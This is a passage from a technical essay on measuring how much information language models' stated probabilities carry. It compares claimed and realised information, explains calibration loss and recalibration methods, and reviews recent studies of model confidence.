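There is a good case that stated probabilities behave as Bayesian posteriors. The coherence coefficient rises with model size in several families, reasoning brings the same model much closer to the exact posterior, and recent models do some of these tasks almost without error. These results suggest that departures from Bayes' rule occur mostly in small or old models, or in models that have to answer without reasoning first. Many of the worst results come from such models, including Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.2 1B.

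The argument that models depart systematically from Bayesian updating is that their errors follow a pattern. Models overreact to contradiction, give a user's view more weight than a stranger's, count copies as new evidence and become more confident after seeing their own answers. Larger models don't reliably make smaller errors. Atwell and colleagues found that Mistral 7B had a larger error than Llama 3.2 1B, and that Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, did about as well as Claude Haiku 4.5. Imran and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Fluri and colleagues that GPT-4 was no more consistent with Bayes' rule than GPT-3.5, and suspect that this disagrees with their own results because the two studies used different measures. The largest model Imran and colleagues tested has about 14 billion parameters, and none of their models had post-training.

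Both readings can be right, because the tests differ in where the likelihoods come from. The nearly perfect scores come from prompts that supply every number, so the model only has to calculate the posterior. Strong reasoning models can now do such calculations, and with code they can do difficult ones. A newspaper article doesn't come with likelihoods, so the model has to judge how much more probable the article would be under one answer than another. Of these studies, only the games of 20 Questions test reasoning models on likelihoods they judge themselves, and facts about animals are an easy case. Even there, a model passes by agreeing with its own judgements, whether or not they are accurate, so the reader who trusts the 70% notes too much would pass.

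The errors can also bias claimed information in either direction. Overreaction and double counting increase the divergence, while small updates and repeated priors reduce it. Haiku and Luna made opposite errors on the same cases. A researcher therefore can't correct for these errors with one general factor, and a comparison of two models' bits may mainly reflect which errors each model makes.

### Posteriors without beliefs

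None of the formulas requires the model to have an internal belief. A stated posterior is a rule that assigns a distribution to each signal, and calibration compares those distributions with actual outcomes. The formulas would apply equally to a printed card that reads "0.7 if the note points to yes, 0.3 if it points to no". Atwell and colleagues adopt this position explicitly, using "belief" for the probabilities a model gives when asked, treating these as "behavioral commitments", and making no assumption about what lies behind them.

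The subjective reading depends more on the model having an inner belief, because it takes the divergence as a measure of how far the evidence moved that belief. The belief should persist when the question is reworded, and it should show in what the model does as well as in what it reports. The experiments with advice offer some support for such a belief. Gemma's confidence in its first answer predicted whether it would later change that answer, even when the answer was hidden from it, so the token probabilities captured something that carried over to a later choice.

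The contradictions between separate chats are evidence against the model holding a single belief. If a model puts the probability of a blockade at 35% in one conversation and implies 12% in another, there is no more reason to treat one figure as its belief than the other. *From Prompts to Posteriors* attributes such conflicts to the lack of a lasting representation shared across conversations, since the same models are mostly coherent within one conversation. Imran and colleagues add that token probabilities may not accurately reflect the beliefs that guide a model's actions. Before concluding that a text changed a model's belief, a researcher should therefore check that the change also appears under another wording and in the model's later choices.

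## How miscalibration distorts the measurement

Claimed information weights each log ratio by the model's own stated probability. Overconfidence therefore inflates the figure twice, because both the log ratios and their weights are too large. Realised information uses outcomes as the weights instead. For each case, take the value y that turned out true and compute

log₂ [q(y|x) / π(y)]

Realised information is the average of this quantity over cases. In the running example, a reader who states 70% for the answer the note points to gets 0.485 bits when the note is right and −0.737 bits when it is wrong. The notes are right 70% of the time, so the average is 0.119 bits, the same as the claimed information.

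Realised information is negative when the reference prior would have predicted the outcomes better than the stated posteriors did. For example, Duersch and Catanach found a value of −7.11 bits for one mislabelled digit.

### A lower bound on mutual information

Let the base rate be the reference prior. Writing the average out and inserting the exact posterior p(y|x) into the log ratio gives

realised information = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [q(y|x) / p(y)]

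= Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(y|x) / p(y)] − Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(y|x) / q(y|x)]

= I(X;Y) − Σₓ p(x) D(p(·|x)‖q(·|x))

The first sum is the mutual information, by Lindley's identity. The second is the average KL divergence of the exact posterior from the stated one, which can't be negative. So realised information never exceeds the mutual information. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) notes in its proof that the two are equal only if the stated posterior matches the exact one for almost every signal.

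This bound comes from *The IM Algorithm* (Barber and Agakov, 2003), which gives a method for maximising the information sent over noisy channels, where mutual information is usually hard to compute. The method is variational, meaning that it replaces the unknown posterior with an adjustable approximation. The same algebra applies to a language model's stated posteriors, which are a fixed approximation. *AccretionLink* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) states the result in this form. It studies how much a profiler can infer about people's private attributes from their public posts, and uses the bound to measure how much a given profiler actually extracts.

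Alpay and Alpay also show that with a reference prior other than the base rate, realised information gains an extra term, D(p‖π), and may exceed the mutual information. The bound also fails for models that already have the answers, such as the earlier one with the coin-toss notes, which would realise 0.919 bits.

*Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) gives an upper bound that exceeds the mutual information by the average of D(q(·|x)‖p(·|x)), the same divergence with its arguments swapped. But computing this bound requires the probability of the signal given the target, which nobody knows when the signal is a newspaper article. Claimed information doesn't require that probability, but it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

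### What different reports claim and realise

The table below shows both measures for the notes that are right 70% of the time. Each row describes a reader who always states the same probability for the answer the note points to. The mutual information is 0.119 bits in every row.

| Probability stated for the note's answer | Claimed information (bits) | Realised information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
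| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.007 | 0.051 |
| 70% | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| 80% | 0.278 | 0.078 |
| 86% | 0.416 | −0.003 |
| 95% | 0.714 | −0.348 |
| 99% | 0.919 | −1.003 |
| 30% (70% for the wrong answer) | 0.119 | −0.370 |

Claimed and realised information both rise with the stated probability up to 70%. Beyond that, claimed information keeps rising while realised information falls. At about 86%, the reader does no better than someone who ignores the notes and says 50%. The earlier reader who states 95% claims 0.714 bits but would do better by saying 50%.

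For the underconfident reader who states 55%, by contrast, the claimed information (0.007 bits) is less than the realised information (0.051 bits). Underconfidence also loses less information. Stating 55% loses 0.068 of the available 0.119 bits, while stating 95% loses 0.467 bits. Claimed information can't exceed 1 bit here, but realised information has no lower limit, because the loss grows without bound as the probability a reader gives the true answer approaches zero.

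The last row shows the earlier reader who reverses every note. This reader claims exactly the mutual information but realises −0.370 bits, so a claimed figure that matches a known mutual information does not prove that the reports behind it are calibrated.

### The gap formula

Subtracting realised from claimed information leaves a short formula, because both average the same log ratios and differ only in the weights:

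claimed − realised = Σₓ p(x) Σ_y [q(y|x) − p(y|x)] log₂ [q(y|x) / π(y)]

For a yes/no target with a base rate of 50%, and a reader who always gives probability c to an answer that is right with frequency a, the gap is (c − a) log₂ [c / (1 − c)]. With c = 0.95 and a = 0.7, the stated probabilities imply 0.714 bits, but scoring them against the outcomes gives −0.348 bits, so the gap is 0.25 × 4.25 ≈ 1.06 bits. When c is above 50%, the gap is positive if the reader is overconfident and negative if underconfident.

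To see what calibration does to the gap, group the signals that lead to the same report. Within a group the log ratio is constant, so only the group's average of p(y|x) matters, and that average is the frequency of y among cases with that report:

claimed − realised = Σ_q P(Q = q) Σ_y [q(y) − P(Y = y | Q = q)] log₂ [q(y) / π(y)]

If the reports are fully calibrated, every bracket is zero, so the gap is zero for any reference prior. This holds even if the reports aren't exact posteriors. For example, the earlier reader who ignored the signatures on the notes both claimed and realised 0.119 bits, although the signed notes carried 0.266 bits.

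Realised information can therefore fall short of the mutual information either because the reports leave out part of the signal or because they are miscalibrated:

I(X;Y) − realised information = I(X;Y|Q) + calibration loss

The calibration loss is the KL divergence of the frequencies observed for each report from the report itself, averaged over reports. The reader who ignored the signatures has a shortfall of 0.147 bits, all from missed signal, while the reader who reverses the notes has a shortfall of 0.489 bits, all from calibration loss.

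A gap of zero between claimed and realised information doesn't prove calibration, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a reader gets two equally common kinds of notes, and states 80% after notes that are right 70% of the time and 70% after notes that are right about 86% of the time. Claimed and realised information are both about 0.20 bits, even though the reader has more confidence in the less reliable notes. The notes actually carry about 0.27 bits.

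### Why top-answer calibration is not enough

Most calibration studies check only the probability a model gives its top answer, while the gap formula adds up errors over every value of the target. Suppose three answers are equally common, and after each signal a model gives its top answer 60%, a second answer 40% and the third 0%. Those answers are correct 60%, 20% and 20% of the time. The model passes any test of top-answer calibration, even though its other two probabilities are each wrong by 20 percentage points.

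The claimed information is log₂ 3 minus the entropy of (0.6, 0.4, 0), or 1.585 − 0.971 ≈ 0.61 bits. The signals carry log₂ 3 minus the entropy of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), or about 0.21 bits. The claimed amount is therefore nearly three times the true amount, and all of the error comes from how the model splits the remaining 0.4 between the other two answers. The realised information is minus infinity, because the model gives probability zero to an answer that is right in a fifth of cases.

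The infinity comes from the zero probability, but the problem remains without a zero. If the model gives the third answer 1% and the second 39%, the claimed information is still 0.55 bits and the realised information is −0.46 bits.

Top-answer calibration is enough when the reference is uniform and the reports always divide the remaining probability evenly. The log ratio in the formula is then the same for all the other answers, so their errors cancel as long as the favourite's probability is right. A researcher who has only the model's confidence in its favourite can therefore divide the rest evenly. If the answers are equally common, the result may be too low but not too high. For example, if the true frequencies had been 60%, 40% and 0%, this procedure would have given 0.21 bits for signals that carry 0.61.

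### Base models and instruction tuning

Base models have some reason to be well calibrated, because their training rewards the same log score that appears in realised information. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that nearly all the base models it tested were well calibrated over the meanings of short answers, and it offers an explanation. If a model were right only 60% of the time when it put 70% of its probability on one meaning, shifting some probability away from that meaning would reduce its training loss. Training should already have made such an easy improvement, provided that the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give an answer. This condition fails when the model has to reason its way to an answer, which fits the finding that base models lose their calibration on mathematics problems when they work through them first. Only one step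 of the explanation is fully proved, and the experiments test top-answer calibration.

Instruction tuning is a form of post-training with other goals. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions. It checked the probabilities of all four options instead of only the most probable one, which is closer to what claimed information requires. Its measure, expected calibration error, groups similar probabilities and averages the distance between stated probability and observed frequency across groups.

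| Model | Token probabilities | P(True) | Stated percentage | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 0.057 | 0.027 | 0.173 | 0.275 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, tuned | 0.109 | 0.113 | 0.414 | 0.451 |
| Qwen3 30B, base | 0.040 | 0.133 | 0.404 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3 30B, tuned | 0.137 | 0.194 | 0.676 | 0.567 |
| Gemma 3 27B, base | 0.103 | 0.043 | 0.521 | 0.336 |
| Gemma 3 27B, tuned | 0.245 | 0.318 | 0.677 | 0.456 |

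The tuned models ran in their usual chat format. P(True) is the probability of the token "true" after the model is asked whether a proposed answer is correct, and the last column uses verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high", converted into numbers. For the last three methods, the model rated each option separately. Only one option in four is correct, so an error of 0.68 means the tuned models also gave high percentages to wrong options. Such ratings are far from forming a probability distribution, and rescaling them to add up to one would mostly produce reports near the uniform distribution.

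Models are overconfident partly because the answer they are rating seems to be their own. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attributed an answer to the model instead of the user, average confidence rose by 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for confidence expressed in words. Attributing the answer to the user is an easy way to improve calibration, though the tuned models still didn't match the base models.

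Tuning doesn't always worsen calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) measured calibration on 500 user requests that models had to sort by purpose. Tuning increased the calibration error in five of eight pairs of models and reduced it in the other three, in one case from 0.220 to 0.085. So a researcher can't infer a model's calibration on a task from how its maker trained it.

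### Intervals that are too narrow

The results are worse for numerical targets. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic et al., 2026) asked eleven models to estimate 400 population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious, and to give a 95% interval for each. The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Larger models did better (42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5). Greater reasoning effort widened the intervals overall but didn't significantly change how often they contained the true value.

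If the stated distributions and the models' errors are both normal, intervals that contain the truth 44% of the time are about 3.4 times too narrow, and those that contain it 9% of the time are about 17 times too narrow. Halving the width of a distribution adds one bit to its KL divergence from a flat reference over a wide range. The claimed information would therefore be too high by roughly 1.7 bits in the first case and 4.1 bits in the second.

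Using the model's own prior as the reference only partly removes this error. If the prior and posterior are too narrow by the same factor, the errors in width cancel, but the contribution of any shift in the centre is overstated. For normal distributions, a shift adds to the KL divergence in proportion to the square of its size relative to the prior's width, so a prior that is 3.4 times too narrow makes the shift appear more than 11 times as informative as it is.

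The direction of the errors also depended on the subject. On questions from an American health survey, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. Their estimates were good for rare conditions but much less accurate for common ones.

### Frontier models

Frontier models are no longer uniformly overconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of them on 200 unpublished four-choice questions. Some questions required spatial reasoning, some required exact calculation, some asked for a particular word from a famous book, and some had answers that a model couldn't know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial questions and on words from books.

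The scores were Brier scores, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. Larger models had better scores than smaller ones of the same generation, but Flash-Lite, one of Google's newer models in the study, had the worst score of all.

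*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split in a test of five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The first two columns of the table below give the paper's figures for average stated confidence and accuracy. The other columns convert these into bits relative to a uniform reference over the four options, assuming for simplicity that each model stated its average confidence on every question and divided the remaining probability evenly among the other three options.

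| Model | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Claimed information (bits) | Realised information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 98.7% | 49.8% | 1.88 | −1.95 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 78.4% | 1.42 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.8% | 75.0% | 1.41 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 82.8% | 0.99 | 1.06 |

Mistral ranks highest on claimed information from these questions and GPT-5 lowest, but the two swap places on realised information. Mistral's stated probabilities predict the answers much worse than a uniform guess would, although the model is right about half the time.

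Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings that clinical details might be missing, and they regard the models' nearly unchanged confidence as a failure. This seems too harsh, because the clinical content stayed the same and accuracy hardly changed, so a calibrated model's confidence should have hardly changed either. Their other test, which replaced the correct option with one saying the information was insufficient, gives better evidence of miscalibration. GPT-5 chose this option in only 19% of cases and was 69% confident on average. Llama chose it in 16% and was 97% confident, although its token probabilities for the answers it chose averaged only 28%. A model can therefore state a confident distribution over wrong answers when the true one isn't listed, and even GPT-5, the best calibrated of the five models on the ordinary questions, often did so.

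### Easy and hard questions

Task difficulty explains part of the disagreement between studies. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* uses a test, *LifeEval*, designed to compare calibration across levels of difficulty. Models were more overconfident on hard tasks and were underconfident on the easiest.

Results on more recent models fit this pattern. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on trivia questions, and the models answered over 90% correctly. The confidence they stated with their answers was close to calibrated, with calibration errors of 0.029 for DeepSeek and 0.048 for Sonnet. When asked in a second prompt how likely its answer was to be right, DeepSeek became underconfident, stating 78% on average when its accuracy was 91%. Rewording that second prompt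 moved individual confidence scores by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. These figures are rough because the study kept only 99 questions and each model got fewer than ten wrong.

Errors in the answer key can also make a model look overconfident. Meyer and colleagues checked every answer that the automatic scoring marked wrong and found several that were right, such as "Hazell" where the key had "James Hazell". Correcting these and removing one disputed question raised DeepSeek's measured accuracy from 86% to 91%. Realised information is especially sensitive to such errors, because a correct answer with a probability of 99% subtracts several bits if it is marked wrong.

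At the other extreme of difficulty, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state that chance for each. After they removed problems that were badly stated or already solved, 87 remained. The model had given these an average chance of 62%, but settled only nine, or 10%.

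If the target is whether the model settles a problem and the reference is the actual success rate, the published averages for each range of forecasts give a claimed information of about 1.16 bits and a realised information of about −0.84 bits. The target's entropy is only 0.48 bits, so the claimed information is more than twice the amount available. The design probably exaggerates the error somewhat, because a model that picks problems by their estimated chances of success will tend to pick those it has overestimated. Its forecasts for conjectures in general may be less inflated.

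The errors can be just as large on hard multiple-choice questions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) used ten-option questions, of which its main models answered only 16% to 29% correctly. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by their token probabilities.

Stated probabilities can also vary too little. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) had models describe the likelihood of predicted events in words, and all of them, including GPT-5.4, used a narrow range of moderate expressions regardless of the actual uncertainty. Some of this caution may be appropriate, as the study acknowledges. But converting these words into probabilities would make strong and weak evidence appear to contain nearly the same amount of information.

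### Do rankings survive?

Many uses of claimed information require only a ranking, such as which of two texts is more informative about a topic. If one model reads both texts and distorts its probabilities in the same way each time, the ranking may still be right even though the numbers are wrong. For example, a reader might double the log odds of every correct posterior. After notes that are right 60%, 70% and 90% of the time, it would state 69%, 84% and 99%. It would then claim 0.11, 0.38 and 0.90 bits of information, when the correct amounts are 0.03, 0.12 and 0.53 bits. The claimed amounts rank the notes correctly but give the wrong ratios between them.

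The argument works here because each kind of note has a single reliability. When we average over notes of different reliability, a constant distortion can reverse the order. Suppose one source's notes are always 70% reliable. A second source's notes are signed, and a quarter of them come from an expert who is right 90% of the time, while the rest come from someone who guesses. The second source is slightly more informative, at 0.133 bits against 0.119. But for the reader who doubles log odds, the claimed information is 0.226 bits for the second source and 0.377 for the first.

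Overconfidence of this kind favours sources that give a little information in every case over those that give a lot in a few cases. Halving the log odds does the opposite. If the expert writes only a fifth of the notes, the second source carries 0.106 bits and is less informative than the first, but a reader who halves the log odds would rank the second source higher, at 0.038 bits to 0.032. The models that Imran and colleagues tested moved their log odds a little less than half as far as their own likelihoods implied, so distortions of this size are realistic.

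The distortion also often varies with difficulty. Models are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which pushes the information estimates for hard and easy topics closer together and can reverse their order. Suppose a model states 85% on a hard topic where it is right 60% of the time, and 80% on an easy topic where it is right 90% of the time. The text on the hard topic appears to carry 0.39 bits and the text on the easy topic 0.28. The true amounts are 0.03 and 0.53.

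A model's stated confidence can also depend on the rest of the prompt. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models rated their confidence in partial solutions, and on average they gave the same reasoning lower confidence under the baseline prompt than under prompts with altered context. Two texts that contain the same information about the target could therefore differ in claimed information if one is longer or includes more irrelevant material.

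Changing the elicitation method can also change the ranking. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) separately averaged the confidence expressed in words and the confidence derived from token probabilities for each combination of task, model and prompt. The two averages were weakly correlated in base models (r = 0.26) and practically uncorrelated in instruction-tuned ones (r = −0.005). Correlations between averages don't show how well the two methods agree on individual questions, but these give little reason to expect the same ranking from both.

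Miscalibrated probabilities can still rank individual cases well. When one settled and one unsettled conjecture were picked at random, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had given the settled one the higher forecast about 71% of the time. It settled four of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of 75% or more, compared with five of the other 70. Khaitan and colleagues reasonably conclude that the forecasts can help mathematicians decide what to try first. But stated confidence doesn't always rank cases even this well. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested how well six frontier models can tell an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether they were right or higher when they were wrong. Average confidence also differed widely between models, so the number mainly indicated which model had answered.

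Ranking cases by how likely an answer is to be right is also easier than ranking sources by how much information they carry. A source's claimed information depends on the size of every probability, including the probabilities of answers the model rejects, and averaging does not remove errors in their size.

Realised information is a safer basis for comparing sources because it penalises overconfidence, but a difference in realised information isn't necessarily a difference in mutual information. Alpay and Alpay used it to compare two ways of choosing eight posts from a person's profile, one random and one favouring posts with revealing cues. Favouring revealing cues gave their profiler 0.023 bits more. They point out that the profiler's error, the divergence of the exact posterior from the stated one, may differ between the two selections, so the posts may not be more informative by that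 amount. In another test, a program chose posts using the profiler's scores, without access to the true attributes. Of the 109 attributes the profiler had inferred correctly from random posts, six changed to a wrong value with a stated probability of at least 80% when it read the program's selection, although every post was genuine.

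## Estimates that are checked against outcomes

A researcher who knows the true answers in some cases can find out how much of the claimed information is real, and can often correct part of the error. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the cases with known answers at random into a fitting set and a test set, and estimate the base rate.
2. Score the reports in the test set against the base rate, which gives realised information.
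3. Use the fitting set to learn a correction from stated to observed probabilities, apply it to the test set and score again.
4. Publish the claimed, realised and recalibrated figures side by side, with intervals.

Suppose a model reads notes about yes/no questions, and the answer to half of the questions is yes. It assigns its favoured answer a probability of 99%, 90% or 60%, and is equally reliable whether that answer is yes or no.

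| Stated probability | Share of cases | How often right | Claimed (bits) | Realised (bits) | Information in the report (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 30% | 85% | 0.919 | −0.009 | 0.390 |
| 90% | 40% | 70% | 0.531 | −0.103 | 0.119 |
| 60% | 30% | 55% | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Average | | 70% | 0.497 | −0.044 | 0.167 |

The model's stated probabilities imply half a bit of information per note, but they predict the answers slightly worse than a constant 50% would. They still contain some information, because answers with higher stated probabilities are right more often. The last column shows how much, calculated by replacing each stated probability with the observed frequency.

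### Splitting the log score

The difference between the last two columns is the calibration loss. To see this, group the cases by report and insert the observed frequencies into the log ratio:

realised information = Σ_q P(Q = q) Σ_y P(Y = y | Q = q) log₂ [q(y) / p(y)]

= I(Q;Y) − Σ_q P(Q = q) D(P(Y | Q = q)‖q)

The last sum is the calibration loss. In the example it is 0.211 bits, and 0.167 − 0.211 = −0.044. Subtracting both sides from the entropy of the target gives the average log loss, which is the average surprise at the true answer:

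average log loss = H(Y) − I(Q;Y) + calibration loss

This is the logarithmic form of the Murphy decomposition, whose terms forecasters call uncertainty, resolution and miscalibration. Pohle traces the decomposition to a 1973 paper by the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who applied it to the squared error of yes/no forecasts. Later work extended it to logarithmic scores, so that all three terms are measured in bits.

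The split shows whether recalibration is worth trying. Pohle applied a version of it to forecasts of American inflation and growth, which are much worse for the next quarter than for the current one. The forecasts showed no sign of miscalibration, so the drop came from a loss of resolution, which recalibration could not have fixed. The model in the example, by contrast, is miscalibrated, which recalibration can correct.

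### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling corrects every report with a single number T:

q_T(y) = q(y)^(1/T) / Σ_z q(z)^(1/T)

A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 moves them apart. For a yes/no target, the adjustment divides the log odds by T. The researcher picks the T that gives the best average log score on the fitting set. In the example, the best value is about 2.6, which turns 99%, 90% and 60% into 85%, 70% and 54%. Realised information rises from −0.044 to 0.167 bits, which is nearly all the information the reports contain.

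Temperature scaling works this well only when the model is overconfident or underconfident to a similar degree throughout. It can't correct a wrong prior, because it leaves a stated 50% unchanged. The earlier reader starts from 50% when the base rate is 90%, and states 70% or 30% for yes after each note. The best temperature for this reader is exactly 1, so realised information stays at −0.41 bits. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the log odds. With a constant of ln 9, the log odds of the base rate, the reports become 95.5% and 79.4%. These are the exact posteriors, so realised information rises to the full 0.044 bits.

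Isotonic regression assumes only that the corrected probability should never fall as the stated probability rises. It sorts the cases by stated probability and finds the non-decreasing step function closest to the outcomes. Where a group with a higher stated probability was right less often than the group below it, the method merges the two and assigns both their combined frequency. The reader in an earlier example stated 80% after notes that were right 70% of the time and 70% after equally common notes that were right 86% of the time. Isotonic regression gives both groups 78%. The corrected probabilities are perfectly calibrated but contain 0.24 bits of information, down from 0.27 in the original reports.

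Isotonic regression is also easier to overfit because it is more flexible. If the fitting set has twelve reports of 97% and all twelve were right, the method changes 97% to 100%, and a single wrong 97% report in the test set then makes realised information minus infinity. Scoring on separate cases exposes such mistakes. For targets with several answers, a single temperature still works, but isotonic regression has to adjust each answer's probability separately and then rescale them to sum to 100%.

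With 500 test cases, the example would typically give these results:

| Figure | Estimate (bits) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed | 0.50 | 0.47 to 0.53 |
| Realised | −0.04 | −0.18 to 0.10 |
| Recalibrated | 0.17 | 0.11 to 0.22 |

Claimed information is the least trustworthy figure but has the narrowest interval. It varies little from sample to sample because it ignores the outcomes, so its interval doesn't reflect miscalibration. The recalibrated interval is also slightly too narrow, because it leaves out the uncertainty in the fitted temperature. Repeating the whole procedure on resampled data, including the fitting, would account for this.

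A researcher can also apply a fitted correction to new cases of the same kind whose answers are unknown, then compute claimed information from the corrected reports as usual. If the claimed and realised information of the corrected reports clearly differ on the test set, some miscalibration remains.

### What the report has dropped

Recalibration changes the probabilities a model states, but it can't separate cases to which the model gave the same probability. By the data processing inequality, a corrected report contains at most I(Q;Y), the information about the outcome in the original report. No correction can raise the earlier reader who ignored the signatures on the notes above 0.119 of the available 0.266 bits.

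*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model that has 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time. All of its errors come from confusing minutes with hours. Its confidence is calibrated, but anyone who knew which questions cause this confusion could predict every error. The type of question therefore carries h(0.8) ≈ 0.722 bits of information about whether an answer is right, and the model's confidence carries none.

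Dey and colleagues split the squared loss into outcome noise, information hidden by the score, and mapping error. For log loss, the corresponding terms are H(Y|X), I(X;Y|Q) and the calibration loss, and recalibration reduces only the last. Their experiments show that the hidden information can matter in practice. They used small open models' internal states and answer probabilities to predict whether the models had answered correctly, then compressed these predictions into a correction of the original confidence score. On a set of yes/no reading questions, the compression raised the squared loss by 0.012 to 0.017 for all four models tested.

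A correction can yield more information than I(Q;Y) if it uses more than the report, for example by treating questions about time separately. This improves predictions, but the extra information comes from the researcher's knowledge of the question type, so it shouldn't count as information in the model's report.

### When the questions change

A correction fitted on one kind of question can make the stated probabilities worse on another. In an earlier example, a model stated 85% on a hard topic where it was right 60% of the time, and 80% on an easy topic where it was right 90% of the time. The temperature that lowers the 85% to 60% also lowers the 80% to 58%. Realised information on the easy topic then falls from 0.48 to 0.17 bits, out of the 0.53 bits that the signals carry.

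Dey and colleagues try to adapt the correction to new questions without knowing their answers. They use old questions with known answers to train a probe, a second predictor that estimates how likely an answer is to be right. They then apply the probe to answers to the new questions and use isotonic regression to fit the correction to its estimates instead of to outcomes. Across six changes of difficulty, task or subject, the average squared loss was 4.9% to 16.4% lower than with a correction fitted to the old questions' true answers.

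The probe can be wrong on individual questions without harming the correction if its errors cancel among answers with the same stated confidence. In a simulation with three equally inaccurate probes, two had errors that cancelled in this way, and their corrections were almost perfect. The third probe's estimates were always 0.08 too high, so its correction had an excess squared loss of 0.08², or 0.0064, which more data could not reduce.

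Refitting on harder mathematics problems lowered the loss for a Llama model overall but raised it for one subject, and it brought no clear improvement for a Qwen model. Dey and colleagues therefore recommend testing any correction on some new cases with known answers before adopting it.

Their test works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with one unit and stakes part of the current wealth on each test case, winning if the corrected score has a lower loss than the original and losing if it has a higher one. If the correction is no better on average, expected wealth can't grow, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. Dey and colleagues replayed 47,400 comparisons with cached data. The betting test adopted a helpful change in 43% of them, and a more conventional test did so in 15%. The betting test adopted no harmful changes, as judged on held-out cases, so leniency doesn't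 explain its higher rate. Most of the changes it adopted were new predictors rather than corrections of the old score. The test also requires a limit on how much one case can change the loss, so with logarithmic scores the researcher has to set a minimum above zero for the reported probabilities.

A lower loss doesn't guarantee better decisions. In one experiment, a rule accepted answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 and sent the rest for review. A new correction lowered the highest confidence from 0.900015 to 0.899516, and the share of accepted answers fell from 73% to zero.

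### Corrections that use an earlier report

Some errors depend on what the model has just read. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) studies two agents that each see half the cells of a maze and take turns sending a message about the next move. The message is either a single proposed move or a probability for each move. In theory, calibrated probabilities can convey information that a single proposed move leaves out, because an agent would propose the same move whether it was 51% or 99% confident in it.

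Shi and colleagues model two distortions in a yes/no version. If p is an agent's correct probability and r is the other agent's previous report, the agent states

½ + c(p − ½) + λ(r − ½)

A value of c above 1 produces overconfidence, and a positive λ pulls the report towards the other agent's. With c = 1 and λ = 0.5, an agent states 70% if its correct probability is 70% and the previous report was 50%, or if its correct probability is 60% and the previous report was 70%. A correction can't distinguish these cases using the stated 70% alone, but it can if it also uses the previous report.

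Cross-calibration requires a forecast to stay calibrated when another forecast is also taken into account, while ordinary self-calibration considers one forecast alone. Shi and colleagues compared the two in small transformers (the type of network behind language models) trained on the mazes. When they added overconfidence, success fell over four rounds of messages, and self-calibration recovered a substantial part of the loss. When they also added the pull towards the other agent, only the correction that used both reports recovered nearly all of the lost performance. This matters for claimed information whenever the signal contains somebody's opinion, because a researcher who knows that opinion can include it in the correction to remove some of the deference that earlier experiments found in models.

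Shi and colleagues then tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-4.1-mini did slightly better when exchanging stated probabilities instead of moves, while the other three did about as well or worse. A correction fitted on 100 other mazes at least doubled every model's average success rate after four rounds, compared with uncorrected probabilities.

Much of this gain may have little to do with the models' uncertainty. The mazes run from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, replacing the model's report with 50% down and 50% right whenever it favoured up or left worked about as well as the fitted correction. For GPT-5, the fitted correction did slightly better than this rule after several rounds. Scoring against the base rate distinguishes this kind of gain from one that reflects the models' uncertainty,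 because a correction that always returns the base rate scores exactly zero bits.

### A table of answers

A researcher can also ignore the stated probabilities and count how often each reported answer occurs with each true answer. If a model reads 100 of the 70% notes and always repeats their answer, the table of counts has 35 cases in each of the two correct cells and 15 in each of the two wrong ones. These frequencies give a mutual information of 0.119 bits.

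Miscalibration doesn't affect this estimate because it doesn't use stated probabilities. A model that reverses every answer gets the same 0.119 bits. But the table omits the model's confidence. The model with three levels of confidence is right 70% of the time overall, so its table also gives 0.119 bits, while its full reports contain 0.167 bits.

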